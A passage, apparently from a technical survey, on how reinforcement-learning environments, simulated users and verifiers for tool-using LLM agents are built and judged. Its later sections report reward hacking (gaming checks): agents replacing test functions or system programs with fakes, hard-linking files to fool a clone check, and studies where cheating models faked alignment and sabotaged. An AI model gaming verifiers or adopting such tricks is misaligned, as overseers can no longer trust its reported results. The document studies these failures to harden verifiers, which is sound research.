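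Better instructions did not fix the problem either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. In a test on 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### What an agent may learn from an easy user

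These comparisons measure agents that have already been trained, so claims about what an agent learns from such users are partly inference. If the simulated customer always volunteers the order number, an agent that would have asked for it and one that would have guessed it receive the same reward, so GRPO does not favour asking. An agent that never meets an angry customer in training gets no practice at calming one down.

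An agreeable simulated user could also make an agent more careful. In one τ-bench conversation, the agent recommended the wrong lamp and the simulated customer approved it without checking its features. A person might have objected and given the agent a second chance, but the simulated customer did not, so the rollout failed. Training on such failures should teach the agent to check the lamp's features before recommending it, though this too is an inference.

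Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested the obvious remedy of training with less clear users. They replaced some of the simulated user's sentences with "[inaudible]" before the agent saw them, but kept the user's knowledge and goals the same. The table gives success rates (%) for Qwen3.5-4B with a clear user and with a user who had about 40% of sentences replaced. ToolWOZ is a set of booking tasks.

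| Trained with GRPO on | τ²-bench, clear | τ²-bench, masked | ToolWOZ, clear | ToolWOZ, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| clear users | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| masked users | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Masking hurt every model, but training with masked users gave no improvement over training with clear users beyond the noise between runs. Training with clear users also improved success with masked users. These results don't support the simple version of the worry, that training with clear users makes an agent fail with unclear ones.

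The agents had trouble recognising which missing detail mattered. A prompt that made them ask five times as often after a masked message barely changed success. Bao and colleagues also restarted 150 conversations at points where a mask seemed to have removed something the task needed. Restoring the lost text raised success by 11.0 points. A single request to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that remained after an audit, while asking after every masked message recovered only 12%.

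Better credit assignment helped more than changing the simulated user in training. In Bao and colleagues' method, STAGPO, the agent notes before each action what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to find out. Training then compares turns from different rollouts whose notes describe the same situation, so it can credit a useful question separately. On ToolWOZ with masked users, the 4B model reached 81.5% after training with masked users and 80.8% after training with clear ones. The 4B results come from single runs.

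An experiment with real people gives more reason to worry about unrealistic simulated users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter chat assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real users had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%.

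The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator improved its score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator, it scored only 72.9, while the other assistant scored 82.5. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports the highest scores for assistants that practised with specially trained simulators.

The two sets of results are compatible. Masking removes sentences from a user who is otherwise cooperative, and the marker shows the agent where something is missing. Fine-tuning on real conversations changes what the simulated user asks for and how it reacts. But Suh and colleagues' assistants had no tools, and the participants asked for help with writing. On an automated benchmark, the choice of simulator made no significant difference for mathematics and coding, which usually have right answers. Booking a flight also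 has a right answer, but the agent must get the details from the customer, so the benefit for tool-using agents is uncertain.

### When the clock runs while the agent thinks

A simulated user normally waits for the agent to finish, but *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a world that keeps changing while they work. The benchmark runs on Agents Research Environments (ARE), a platform from Meta, and simulates a phone with twelve apps and 101 tools. Each scenario has a starting state and a schedule of events. Some events happen at fixed times, and others happen in response to something, such as a friend's reply to the agent's message. The agent receives notifications of some events before its next step and has to look for the rest.

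The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so the next state depends on both the action and how long the agent took to choose it. For the Markov property to hold, the state has to include the time and any pending events.

In one scenario, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The verifier accepts timed actions from 5 seconds before the target time to 25 seconds after it. Suppose the agent wakes at exactly three minutes and needs one step to check for replies and another to order the cab. At 10 seconds per step, it orders the cab 20 seconds after the target time and passes. At 20 seconds per step, the same actions take 40 seconds and it fails.

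The table gives success rates (%) on a single attempt. "Minimal" and "high" are settings for how much GPT-5 reasons.

| Capability | What makes it difficult | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | many changes, often in a set order | 31.9 | 69.2 | 57.9 | 39.2 |
| Search | facts spread over several apps | 26.2 | 79.6 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
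| Ambiguity | impossible or unclear requests | 20.6 | 51.9 | 24.2 | 18.1 |
| Adaptability | events that require a new plan | 19.2 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Time | deadlines and timed actions | 5.2 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Noise | tool failures and irrelevant events | 13.1 | 35.4 | 27.7 | 20.4 |
| Agent2Agent | other agents control the apps | 11.5 | 17.9 | 27.9 | 20.4 |
| Average | | 18.2 | 42.1 | 34.8 | 25.8 |

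These models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the scores do not show what agents can do now. The conflict between reasoning and speed is more likely to last. More reasoning raised GPT-5's score in every category except Time, where its score dropped to zero. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting generation time against the models, GPT-5 at the high setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4% on the Time tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

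Both models did much worse on these tasks than on Execution, even when their thinking time didn't count. This may be partly because the harness allowed only one tool call at a time, while some scenarios need several actions at nearly the same moment. The score also depends on server speed, because the same model misses fewer deadlines on faster hardware.

If an environment stops the clock while the agent reasons, the agent loses nothing by reasoning slowly unless the reward penalises it. With a running clock, GRPO would favour rollouts in which the agent reasons just long enough. This is an inference, since Gaia2's scores come from testing existing models, not from training them against deadlines.

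### Is a change of mind a change of state?

If the state consists of the facts the environment stores, a customer's wishes may not be part of it. For example, a customer might ask for a refund and then decide to exchange the item instead.

A simulated user's apparent change of mind may be part of the script. Mei Davis's hidden instruction already covers what she wants if she cannot have both the return and the exchange. When she states that preference, her wishes are the same as before, and the agent has only learned more about them from a new observation.

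The simulated customer may also change its request without a script. The language model playing the customer might write that it would prefer an exchange, and its later replies follow from that sentence. Yao and colleagues count the conversation as part of the user's state, so this is a change of state. The agent's own context still doesn't count, but the user's copy of the conversation does, because the environment stores it and computes the next reply from it, just as it computes a tool result from the database. A snapshot that restored the database but not this conversation would leave the customer in the wrong state.

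On this view, a message can change the state without changing any record. For example, an agent that quotes the wrong price may cause the customer to cancel. The definition therefore still holds, provided that the stored facts include everything the simulated user's next reply depends on. A real customer's wishes are stored only in the customer's head, and the agent has to infer them.

The verifier's target database is fixed before the conversation begins, so an agent that follows a simulated user's unscripted change of mind fails the task. Barres and colleagues treat a request that contradicts the user's goal as a critical error by the simulator. Real people can change their minds, but simulating this is fair to the agent only if the target database changes too.

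### The cost of realism

Simulated users are cheap. Barres and colleagues paid about 6 cents per conversation to have GPT-4.1 play the customer. At that price, the simulated user would cost about $450 for a run like Bao and colleagues', which had 64 rollouts at each of 120 steps. The larger difficulties are in resetting, reproducing and grading the rollouts.

A reset has to restore the conversation, the clock and the event queue as well as the database. ARE's world is deterministic for a given starting state and random seed, but the time a model takes to answer varies with server load. Froger and colleagues therefore pause the simulation during outages and then add a simulated generation time.

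Bao and colleagues could not seed their simulated user. Three runs of one training configuration differed by up to 6.1 points, more than the apparent 3-point gains from some kinds of training with masked users. Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the user in τ²-bench, while *MAD-OPD* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and a later release of the benchmark with more than 75 corrected tasks.

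Mistakes by the simulated user also distort the reward, much as random environment failures do. In Barres and colleagues' shop tasks, the user made an error that rendered the task impossible in 12% of conversations. If these errors are independent, about 64% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one such conversation. Better user models should make fewer of these errors.

In Gaia2, an agent's early mistake can make the rest of the scheduled events meaningless, as when a friend is due to reply to an email the agent never sent. When the reference solution is available, ARE therefore checks each turn and continues only if the agent got it right. This saves computation and keeps the scenario coherent, but an agent trained this way would never have to deal with the consequences of mistakes from earlier turns.

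## How success is judged from the final state

A verifier can pass bad work (a false positive) or fail good work (a false negative). The verifier sets the reward, so the agent learns from these errors as well as from correct decisions.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of incorrect attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct attempts that it rejects. If these rates are α and β and the mistakes are random, a correct rollout earns an average reward of 1 − β and an incorrect one earns α, a difference of 1 − α − β. With α = 10% and β = 5%, the difference is 0.85, compared with 1 for a verifier that makes no mistakes. Training still moves the agent in the right direction, but more slowly.

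False positives matter most on hard tasks. Suppose a verifier passes 10% of failed rollouts and all successful ones. If the agent really succeeds half the time, about 9% of the rewarded rollouts are failures. If it succeeds 5% of the time, about 66% are.

Errors in these checks are seldom random. A faulty check tends to pass the same kind of bad work every time, and an agent can learn to produce that work. If one of eight rollouts passes only because of a faulty check and the other seven fail, GRPO with standard-deviation normalization gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a single genuine solution.

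### Grading the invoice task three ways

In the invoice task, the agent had to move two invoices from /inbox to /archive and change nothing else. It overwrote the 2025 Acme invoice, which had the same name as the new one. Suppose that `move` can also give a file a new name, so a careful agent can keep both. Here are three possible verifiers:

- **Name check.** /archive contains files named invoice-acme.txt and invoice-bolt.txt.
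- **Reference check.** The whole final state matches a prepared one, in which the new Acme invoice has the name invoice-acme-2026.txt.
- **Goal-and-limits check.** The texts of both new invoices are in /archive and no longer in /inbox, and every other file is where it was, with the same contents.

| What the agent did | Should it pass? | Name check | Reference check | Goal-and-limits check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
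| Overwrote the 2025 invoice | no | **pass** | fail | fail |
| Moved only the Bolt invoice | no | **pass** | fail | fail |
| Moved both and also archived the lunch menu | no | **pass** | fail | fail |
| Saved the new invoice as invoice-acme-2026.txt | yes | pass | pass | pass |
| Saved the new invoice as invoice-acme-new.txt | yes | pass | **fail** | pass |

The bold entries are mistakes. The name check passes an agent that missed the Acme invoice, because the old file already has the right name. The reference check catches all the damage but rejects a valid choice of file name. Like τ-bench's prepared databases, the reference check works well only if the instruction allows only one correct outcome.

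The goal-and-limits check gets all five cases right, but the builder has to decide what the agent may change. If an agent renames the old invoice to invoice-acme-2025.txt to make room for the new one, the check fails that rollout. The words "change nothing else" justify the failure, although many users wouldn't mind the rename.

### Checking for unintended changes

Judging success from stored data predates the training environments for these agents. *AndroidWorld* (2024), a benchmark of phone tasks, reads files, settings and app databases directly where it can. *AndroidWorld* found this more durable than matching what appears on the screen, which can change even when the underlying data does not. For many apps, the verifier checks for new and deleted database rows.

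According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, checks the final database against several handwritten assertions, all of which must hold. Szot and colleagues, describing the benchmarks they used, note that an agent must also avoid unintended changes. AppWorld's database has about 370,000 rows in 101 tables, so a verifier that checked only the record in the request would miss nearly everything the agent could damage.

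*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final state with a reference state for each of its 507 business tasks. Its verifier reports every field that differs and rejects extra effects such as a duplicate support ticket. The agent may take any route to the reference state and ask extra questions. Thirty tasks add a yes-or-no question about the agent's final message, because a database can't show what the agent told the customer. In Microsoft's description of the benchmark, one such question is whether the reply says that a room preference is not guaranteed.

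A final state also doesn't show anything the agent did and then undid. If the agent archives the lunch menu by mistake and moves it back, the final state is correct. Gaia2's verifier would still reject that rollout, because it compares the agent's writes with a reference sequence and requires the same number of calls to each writing tool. Froger and colleagues prefer this method partly because it distinguishes an agent that was right the first time from one that corrected itself. That seems too strict for editing a calendar entry, but it makes more sense for sending an email, which the agent can't undo.

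*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how much a goal check misses. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each task lists the writes the user has authorised. The damage is the set of writes the agent made that are not on this list. A separate check determines whether the agent reached the goal. In one example, a customer's email is linked to an internal ticket, and the user asks only for a reply to the email. An agent that also comments on the ticket reaches the goal but makes an unauthorised write.

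Eleven models reached the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorised write. These figures include runs on 45 tasks where the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask a question before writing anything. Those tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as reaching the goal. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised write. The models differed far more in how often they made unauthorised writes than in how often they reached the goal. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised writes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

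These are test results, but the choice of checks also affects training. Suppose all eight rollouts of a task reach the goal and one of them also comments on the ticket. If the verifier checks only the goal, all eight receive the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the group. If the verifier also fails rollouts that make other changes, the rollout with the extra comment has an advantage of −2.65, and training discourages the comment.

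### What a filter on verifiers can miss

A builder who generates thousands of tasks can't inspect every verifier by hand. SynthAPI, the pipeline from Szot and colleagues, therefore relies on an automatic filter, which requires the verifier to reject the starting state and accept the result of a reference solution.

Yet all three verifiers from the invoice example could pass this filter, including the name check. The name check rejects the starting state because /archive has no Bolt invoice yet. If a flawed reference solution moves both files and overwrites the 2025 invoice, the name check accepts the result. The reference check also passes the filter if the solution uses the expected file name. The filter tests only two of the many states a rollout could end in, so it can't show whether the verifier ignores damage or rejects valid alternatives.

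In SynthAPI, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes both the verifier and the reference solution. If both reflect the same misreading of the instruction, the verifier will accept the wrong solution. The verifier prompt also specifies only a check that the agent completed the task, and doesn't mention other changes. Every tool has to change the database through a few logged functions, so a verifier could compare that log with a list of permitted changes.

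The omission did not prevent good results on AppWorld, where unintended changes count as failures. But Szot and colleagues used SFT on demonstrations from a strong model, which may rarely have made such changes. RL would depend more on the verifier, because the agent would try many ways of finishing the task and training would reinforce any that passed.

Froger and colleagues test Gaia2's verifier more thoroughly by altering the reference solutions and checking that its decision changes only when it should. For the invoice task, a builder could supply one final state with the 2025 invoice missing and another with a different valid file name. The name check would misjudge the first, and the reference check would misjudge the second. Froger and colleagues point out that such tests catch only the mistakes a builder anticipates, so they also label real rollouts by hand.

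### Code checks, model judges and both together

A language model can act as the verifier by reading the transcript and deciding whether the agent succeeded. Wang and colleagues compared three verifiers in their AWM environments: GPT-5 reading the transcript alone, code comparing the database before and after the rollout, and GPT-5 reading the transcript together with the code's findings. The table shows the trained models' scores in percent.

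| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Judge alone | Code alone | Judge with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BFCLv3 | 54.92 | 51.92 | 55.66 | 64.50 |
| 4B, τ²-Bench | 15.83 | 15.65 | 14.93 | 22.57 |
| 4B, MCP-Universe | 6.15 | 6.70 | 6.15 | 6.70 |
| 8B, BFCLv3 | 53.83 | 55.46 | 60.00 | 65.94 |
| 8B, τ²-Bench | 26.44 | 26.44 | 29.59 | 33.45 |
| 8B, MCP-Universe | 6.70 | 10.62 | 5.59 | 11.17 |
| 14B, BFCLv3 | 61.25 | 65.44 | 65.04 | 70.18 |
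| 14B, τ²-Bench | 36.69 | 31.03 | 29.50 | 39.03 |
| 14B, MCP-Universe | 8.38 | 10.62 | 8.38 | 12.29 |

Training with the code check and the judge together gave the best score, or tied for it, in all nine comparisons. Wang and colleagues describe the judge alone as the weakest option, but it beat the code check alone in six of the nine. Training with the code check alone raised four scores, lowered three and left two unchanged.

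Two cases show how the transcript and a code check of the database can each correct a mistaken verdict based on the other. In one, the agent tried to create a routine, and the database was the same before and after the rollout. A code check that expected a change would have failed the rollout, but the transcript showed that the agent had achieved what the user wanted. In the other, a misleading tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. Both calls succeeded, so a judge could easily have concluded from the transcript that the task was done, but the code check showed that the event the user meant had not changed.

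The code check could award only 0 or 1, while the combined verifier could give partial credit, which can distinguish between rollouts even when all of them fail. Some of the combined verifier's advantage may therefore come from finer grades rather than greater accuracy.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's open recipe for training a 106-billion-parameter model, got good results with the code check alone. One stage of the recipe is RL on AWM tasks, with a reward of 1 or 0 from the code. That stage raised the pass rate on MCP-Atlas from 34.95% to 42.75% and on τ²-Bench's retail tasks from 74.00% to 83.80%.

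Chang and colleagues put most of their preparation into the tasks. They removed every task that neither a strong teacher model nor their own starting model ever passed, then those that their own model always or never solved. This left about 2,000 of the 10,000 tasks. They also modified the servers and made the verifiers more robust. By their account, the filtering replaced the judge in compensating for faults in the environments.

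Code checks are therefore not inherently too brittle for RL, although Wang and colleagues' results might suggest they are. But Chang and colleagues changed the model, tasks and verifiers together and did not test a judge, so their gains don't show that code alone is as good, let alone better. Their filter also mainly addresses false negatives. It removes tasks whose verifiers reject every solution, but it can keep a verifier that passes some bad work.

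Froger and colleagues measured the accuracy of Gaia2's verifier on 450 human-labelled rollouts. The verifier uses code to compare exact values, such as email identifiers, and uses a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, only for flexible text, such as the body of a message. For comparison, they had the same model grade whole rollouts from a list of criteria.

| | Judge alone | Gaia2's verifier |
|---|---|---|
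| Agreement with human labels | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Precision (share of accepted rollouts that were correct) | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Recall (share of correct rollouts that it accepted) | 0.83 | 0.95 |

These figures imply that the judge alone passed about a third of the failed rollouts, while Gaia2's verifier passed fewer than 1%. Both verifiers used Llama 3.3 as the judge, so the improvement came from giving it smaller questions and checking the rest with code. A current model would probably judge better.

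Checking an agent's work against a reference solution rejects some alternative solutions. If the reference solution sends a message through the Chats app, an agent that uses the Messages app fails. Froger and colleagues try to avoid this by writing tasks that make the user's preference clear.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same rollout. Wang and colleagues had three models judge 100 rollouts five times each, showing them the code's findings. GPT-5.1's verdict changed at least once on 9.2% of the rollouts, and Qwen3.5's on 23.7%. Inconsistent verdicts add noise to the reward, though a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

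### A format reward that discourages refusing

AWM's reward also covers how the agent calls tools. After each step, ordinary code checks the format of the agent's output. The agent must list the available tools once, before doing anything else. It may then call only tools on that list, with arguments that fit the schema. If the rollout lasts several turns, it must also include at least one successful call besides the listing. Any violation ends the rollout with a reward of −1.

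The rules worked as Wang and colleagues intended, and formatting errors quickly became rare. Without the rules, the error rate was still above 20% after 50 training steps, and the share of tasks completed levelled off below 40%. Ending faulty rollouts early also shortened the average rollout by about 27%.

But the same rules penalise an agent that looks at the tools, finds none that fits and says so. Suppose a bug makes a task impossible. In four of eight rollouts, the agent lists the tools and declines, which counts as a format error and gets a reward of −1. In the other four, it calls an irrelevant tool, fails the task and gets 0. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the irrelevant calls have a normalised advantage of +1 and the refusals −1. Training therefore makes the model less likely to refuse, even though refusing was right.

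In BFCLv3's hallucination category, which tests this kind of restraint, AWM training changed the scores from 73.93 to 73.70 for the 4B model, from 76.42 to 70.80 for the 8B model and from 77.94 to 78.37 for the 14B model. Wang and colleagues think the format reward probably caused the weakness. This is plausible, but only the 8B model's score dropped substantially, and they didn't retest this category without the reward. The weakness could also arise because none of AWM's tasks has refusal as the intended answer.

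Chang and colleagues dropped the format reward. They put every tool schema in the system prompt, which removed the tool-listing step and the mistakes the agent could make in it.

### How easily agents fool verifiers

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) tested how many verifiers an agent could cheat. The researchers gave 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They told the models to pass the verifier without doing the work, but did not show them its code. A language model judged whether each passing attempt was a cheat. The researchers also checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed cheat and found no false alarms.

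The models cheated successfully on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they cheated successfully against 47 of the 89 verifiers. The models were told to cheat, so these figures measure how many verifiers had a weakness the models could find, not how often an agent would cheat in ordinary training. The true number of weak verifiers is probably higher, since a failed attack doesn't prove that a verifier is sound.

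Many of the cheats worked because the verifier examined only part of the state. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An agent replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer, instead of configuring the display. In another task, the agent had to repair a script that clones a disk image. The verifier checked that the clone existed and had the same bytes as the original. The agent gave the original file a second name, which passed both checks without creating a copy.

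Of the 409 tasks, 238 came from SETA, a collection of automatically generated training environments. Chang and colleagues also took some of their coding agent's training tasks from SETA.

An agent can find such weaknesses without being told to cheat. Froger and colleagues saw this when they used an early version of Gaia2's verifier as the reward in RL. In search tasks, the only write action is the message giving the user the answer, and a language model judges its text. The agent learned to fill the message with increasingly complicated code that contained no answer, and the judge accepted it. Adding the same check on message style to every task stopped the behaviour in later runs.

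The verifier's 99% precision may not hold during training, because the 450 labelled rollouts used to measure it came from agents running Gaia2's scenarios, not from an agent trained against the verifier. RL reinforces whatever earns the reward, so a weakness that almost never appears in ordinary rollouts can become common during training. Rewarding cheating may also give the agent broader bad habits.

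### Finding faults before training

Fuzzing is a common way to test software by automatically generating many unusual inputs and finding the ones it handles wrongly. Ray applies it to verifiers. A generator produces wrong answers of known types, and a loose and a strict version of the verifier grade them. Any answer that only the loose version accepts points to a possible fault.

Ray built loose verifiers with typical mistakes for three sorts of task. They accepted 83.2% of wrong mathematics answers, 86.9% of wrong tool calls and 55.7% of wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. Because Ray inserted the mistakes deliberately, the rates say little about verifiers in use, but adding the checks one at a time shows which of them matter. For tool calls, the verifier first checked only that the required arguments were present:

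| Check added | Wrong tool calls accepted |
|---|---|
| required arguments present | 87.4% |
| correct tool name | 74.8% |
| correct argument values | 37.4% |
| no extra arguments | 24.8% |
| no duplicate arguments | 12.4% |
| nothing around the call | 0% |

Ray also simulated training with a simple search that kept and varied whatever the verifier rewarded. With the loose mathematics verifier, the average reward reached 0.967, but only 15.4% of the answers were correct. With the strict verifier, the average reward was 0.762 and 76.2% of the answers were correct. The search chose from prepared answers and involved no language model, so it shows only that feedback from the reward is enough to find a fault in the verifier. In 94 of 100 trials with the loose mathematics verifier, the search found the fault within two attempts.

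A stricter checker may parse fewer answer formats. Ray tested two existing checkers for mathematics. One could parse 90% of all the answers but accepted 10 of the 60 wrong ones. The other accepted no wrong answers but could parse only 76% of all the answers. Neither rejected any of the 40 correct answers in this test, but a checker that parses fewer formats is more likely to reject a correct answer written in an unexpected way.

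### Repairing verifiers round by round

Zeng and colleagues automate both finding faults in verifiers and repairing them. Their method first moves the verifier to a separate container and copies over only the files the task requires the agent to produce, so the agent can no longer alter the verifier or the programs it depends on.

One copy of a language model then reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, another copy proposes a repair. The repair is accepted only if a review finds that it doesn't weaken the task's requirements, known legitimate solutions still pass, and a fresh agent that has not seen the verifier can solve the task. The next attack targets the repaired verifier.

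The experiment tested whether a weaker model could protect verifiers from stronger ones. GPT-5.6-Luna repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and several models, including the stronger Claude Opus 5, then attacked them. The table shows the percentage of the time that Opus 5's attempts passed when it worked honestly and that its cheating succeeded.

| Verifiers | Honest work | Cheating, no help | Cheating, with known exploits | Cheating, with the verifier's code |
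|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separate container | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| After up to 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| After up to 15 rounds, without the three tests | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |

Separating the verifier from the agent stopped most of the known exploits by itself, but did little against an attacker that could read the verifier's code. Repeated repairs helped more against this attacker, but it still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. An agent in training doesn't normally see the code, but it gets a reward after every rollout, so it can learn about the verifier by trial and error. The figures for a single unaided attack may therefore understate the risk.

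One coding task shows why a single repair is often not enough. The attacker first replaced the tests with its own. After the loop moved the tests out of its reach, the attacker disabled a comparison function they relied on. When the loop replaced that function, the attacker interfered with the replacement. A single repair based on attacks against the original version left the comparison function exposed, and Opus 5 cheated in all three attempts on that version. It failed to cheat in all three attempts on the version that had gone through the full loop.

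The last row of the table shows the results of repairing the verifiers without testing the repairs. The verifiers became slightly harder to cheat, but the pass rate for honest work fell by 20 points compared with the full method. This would be worse for RL overall, because the agent would often receive no reward for good work. The honest pass rate counts every rewarded attempt, so part of the drop could come from blocking cheats that the model tried unprompted, but that is unlikely to explain all 20 points.

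On 155 SETA tasks, the full method reduced Opus 5's unaided cheating from 90.1% to 35.1% of attempts, while its honest pass rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell further, from 92.5% to 84.5%. Zeng and colleagues leave training on repaired verifiers to future work, so it is still unknown how much the cleaner reward would help an agent or how much rejecting valid solutions would hurt it.

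## What agents learn from environments that can be cheated or damaged without cost

Some of the verifiers in Zeng and colleagues' experiments still passed agents that cheated, even after many rounds of repair. Most training environments will therefore contain a few exploits, or ways to pass the verifier without doing the task. The harm depends on how quickly an exploit becomes common during training and whether the agent learns only that exploit or a general habit of cheating.

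### Why a rare exploit spreads

Suppose an agent uses an exploit in 1% of its rollouts, and the exploit always passes. In the other 99%, it works honestly and passes 30% of the time. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies a strategy's share of the rollouts by exp(average reward), then rescales the shares to sum to 1. The ratio of exploiting to honest rollouts then grows by a factor of exp(1 − 0.3), or about 2, per update.

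| Updates | Rollouts that use the exploit | Average reward | Rollouts that really succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.31 | 30% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.35 | 28% |
| 5 | 25% | 0.48 | 22% |
| 7 | 58% | 0.70 | 13% |
| 10 | 92% | 0.94 | 2% |

Someone who watched only the average reward would think that training was going well.

The model assumes that the exploit works on every task, that honest work never improves, and that each update reflects average rewards rather than a sample of rollouts. In real training, an exploit used in 1% of rollouts would appear in only about 8% of groups of eight, so luck matters at the start. The size of each update is also arbitrary. With exp(reward/2) instead of exp(reward), everything would take twice as long.

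In the model, how fast an exploit spreads depends on the gap in reward between the exploit and honest work. If honest work passed 90% of the time, the exploit would need 46 updates instead of seven to reach half of the rollouts. Exploits should therefore spread fastest on tasks that the agent can't yet do.

### Do agents learn the exploits?

Many researchers worry that agents trained in flawed environments learn more than isolated exploits. They argue that training rewards exploits and so makes them common, that the habit of exploiting carries over to other tasks, and that it then widens into other misconduct, such as deceiving people or sabotaging oversight.

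*Steering RL Training* shows that a model can learn to cheat when its environment allows it. Qwen3-4B had to solve programming problems, and a function called `run_tests` checked its code. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model's code could replace the function with one that always passed. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. In every GRPO run, it adopted the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps.

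The trained models cheated on 79% of the test problems. On another 14%, they solved the problem correctly and replaced the function anyway. In some runs, correct solutions became rarer towards the end, which makes sense because a correct solution earns no extra reward once the replacement passes every solution.

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, by contrast, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The research group had built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit and included hints that made the exploits possible to work out. Some of the apparent increase in cheating came from honest attempts that were faulty but passed weak tests, and so counted as hacks.

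The number of problems on which each exploit works may explain the difference. Replacing `run_tests` worked on every problem. If each of 26 exploits works on an equal share of the problems, an agent that tries one of them on every problem earns an average reward of 1/26, or about 0.04. That is less than the 0.30 from honest work in the example above, so training would eliminate the exploit unless the agent learned where to use it.

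Variety doesn't always prevent cheating, though. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 in many different coding environments without telling them about any exploits. Both models learned to cheat reliably. In one environment, the tests differed so much that the builders expected no single exploit to work on all of them. Both models still found one, which was to replace programs such as `bash` with a dummy that always reported success.

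Frontier companies have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), complex cheating became more common during one of the company's training runs, and training reinforced it. The cheating mostly consisted of looking for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network settings and testing the limits of the tools. In another case, an agent that had to recreate a software package used a previously unknown weakness in the testing interface to copy the original, and received a high reward.

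The first premise is therefore well supported for exploits that the agent can find and reuse. EleutherAI's results show that an agent won't necessarily learn to use an exploit just because it exists.

### Does the habit carry over to other tasks?

EleutherAI also tested whether models that learn some exploits go on to use others, by applying supervised fine-tuning on examples of 13 exploit types and testing the models on 13 new ones. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Only GPT-OSS had become much more inclined to cheat, although the two models were about equally able to. These results don't show that RL would produce the same difference.

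Yudelson and Ivanov found a similar carry-over after RL. Their trained models cheated more often than the original models in a chess environment and in several unfamiliar coding tests. In one new environment, the agent could speed up a calculation by obtaining more processors than it was allowed. The trained model instead cheated by doing long calculations before the timer started.

The carry-over was limited. In a maze environment, the agent could have found an easily cheated reward function by searching the file system. It rarely searched, but when it did, it cheated successfully. In other environments, it tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, not a general drive to maximise reward. By contrast, *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacking learned in its small test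 environment generalises robustly to unseen domains.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) compared four models on several tests and found that the models that cheated most in one test didn't tend to cheat most in the others. GLM-5.2 read hidden solutions more often than the other three, but it was the least likely to write code that special-cased faulty tests. The comparison doesn't involve a change in training, but it favours the toolkit explanation over the idea that cheating is a single, general habit.

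### Does cheating widen into other misconduct?

The third premise became prominent in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. "Emergent misalignment" means that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers told models about exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents added to the training data, and then trained them in coding environments that Anthropic used to train its production models. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and committed sabotage. The misalignment appeared in all of the study's evaluations.

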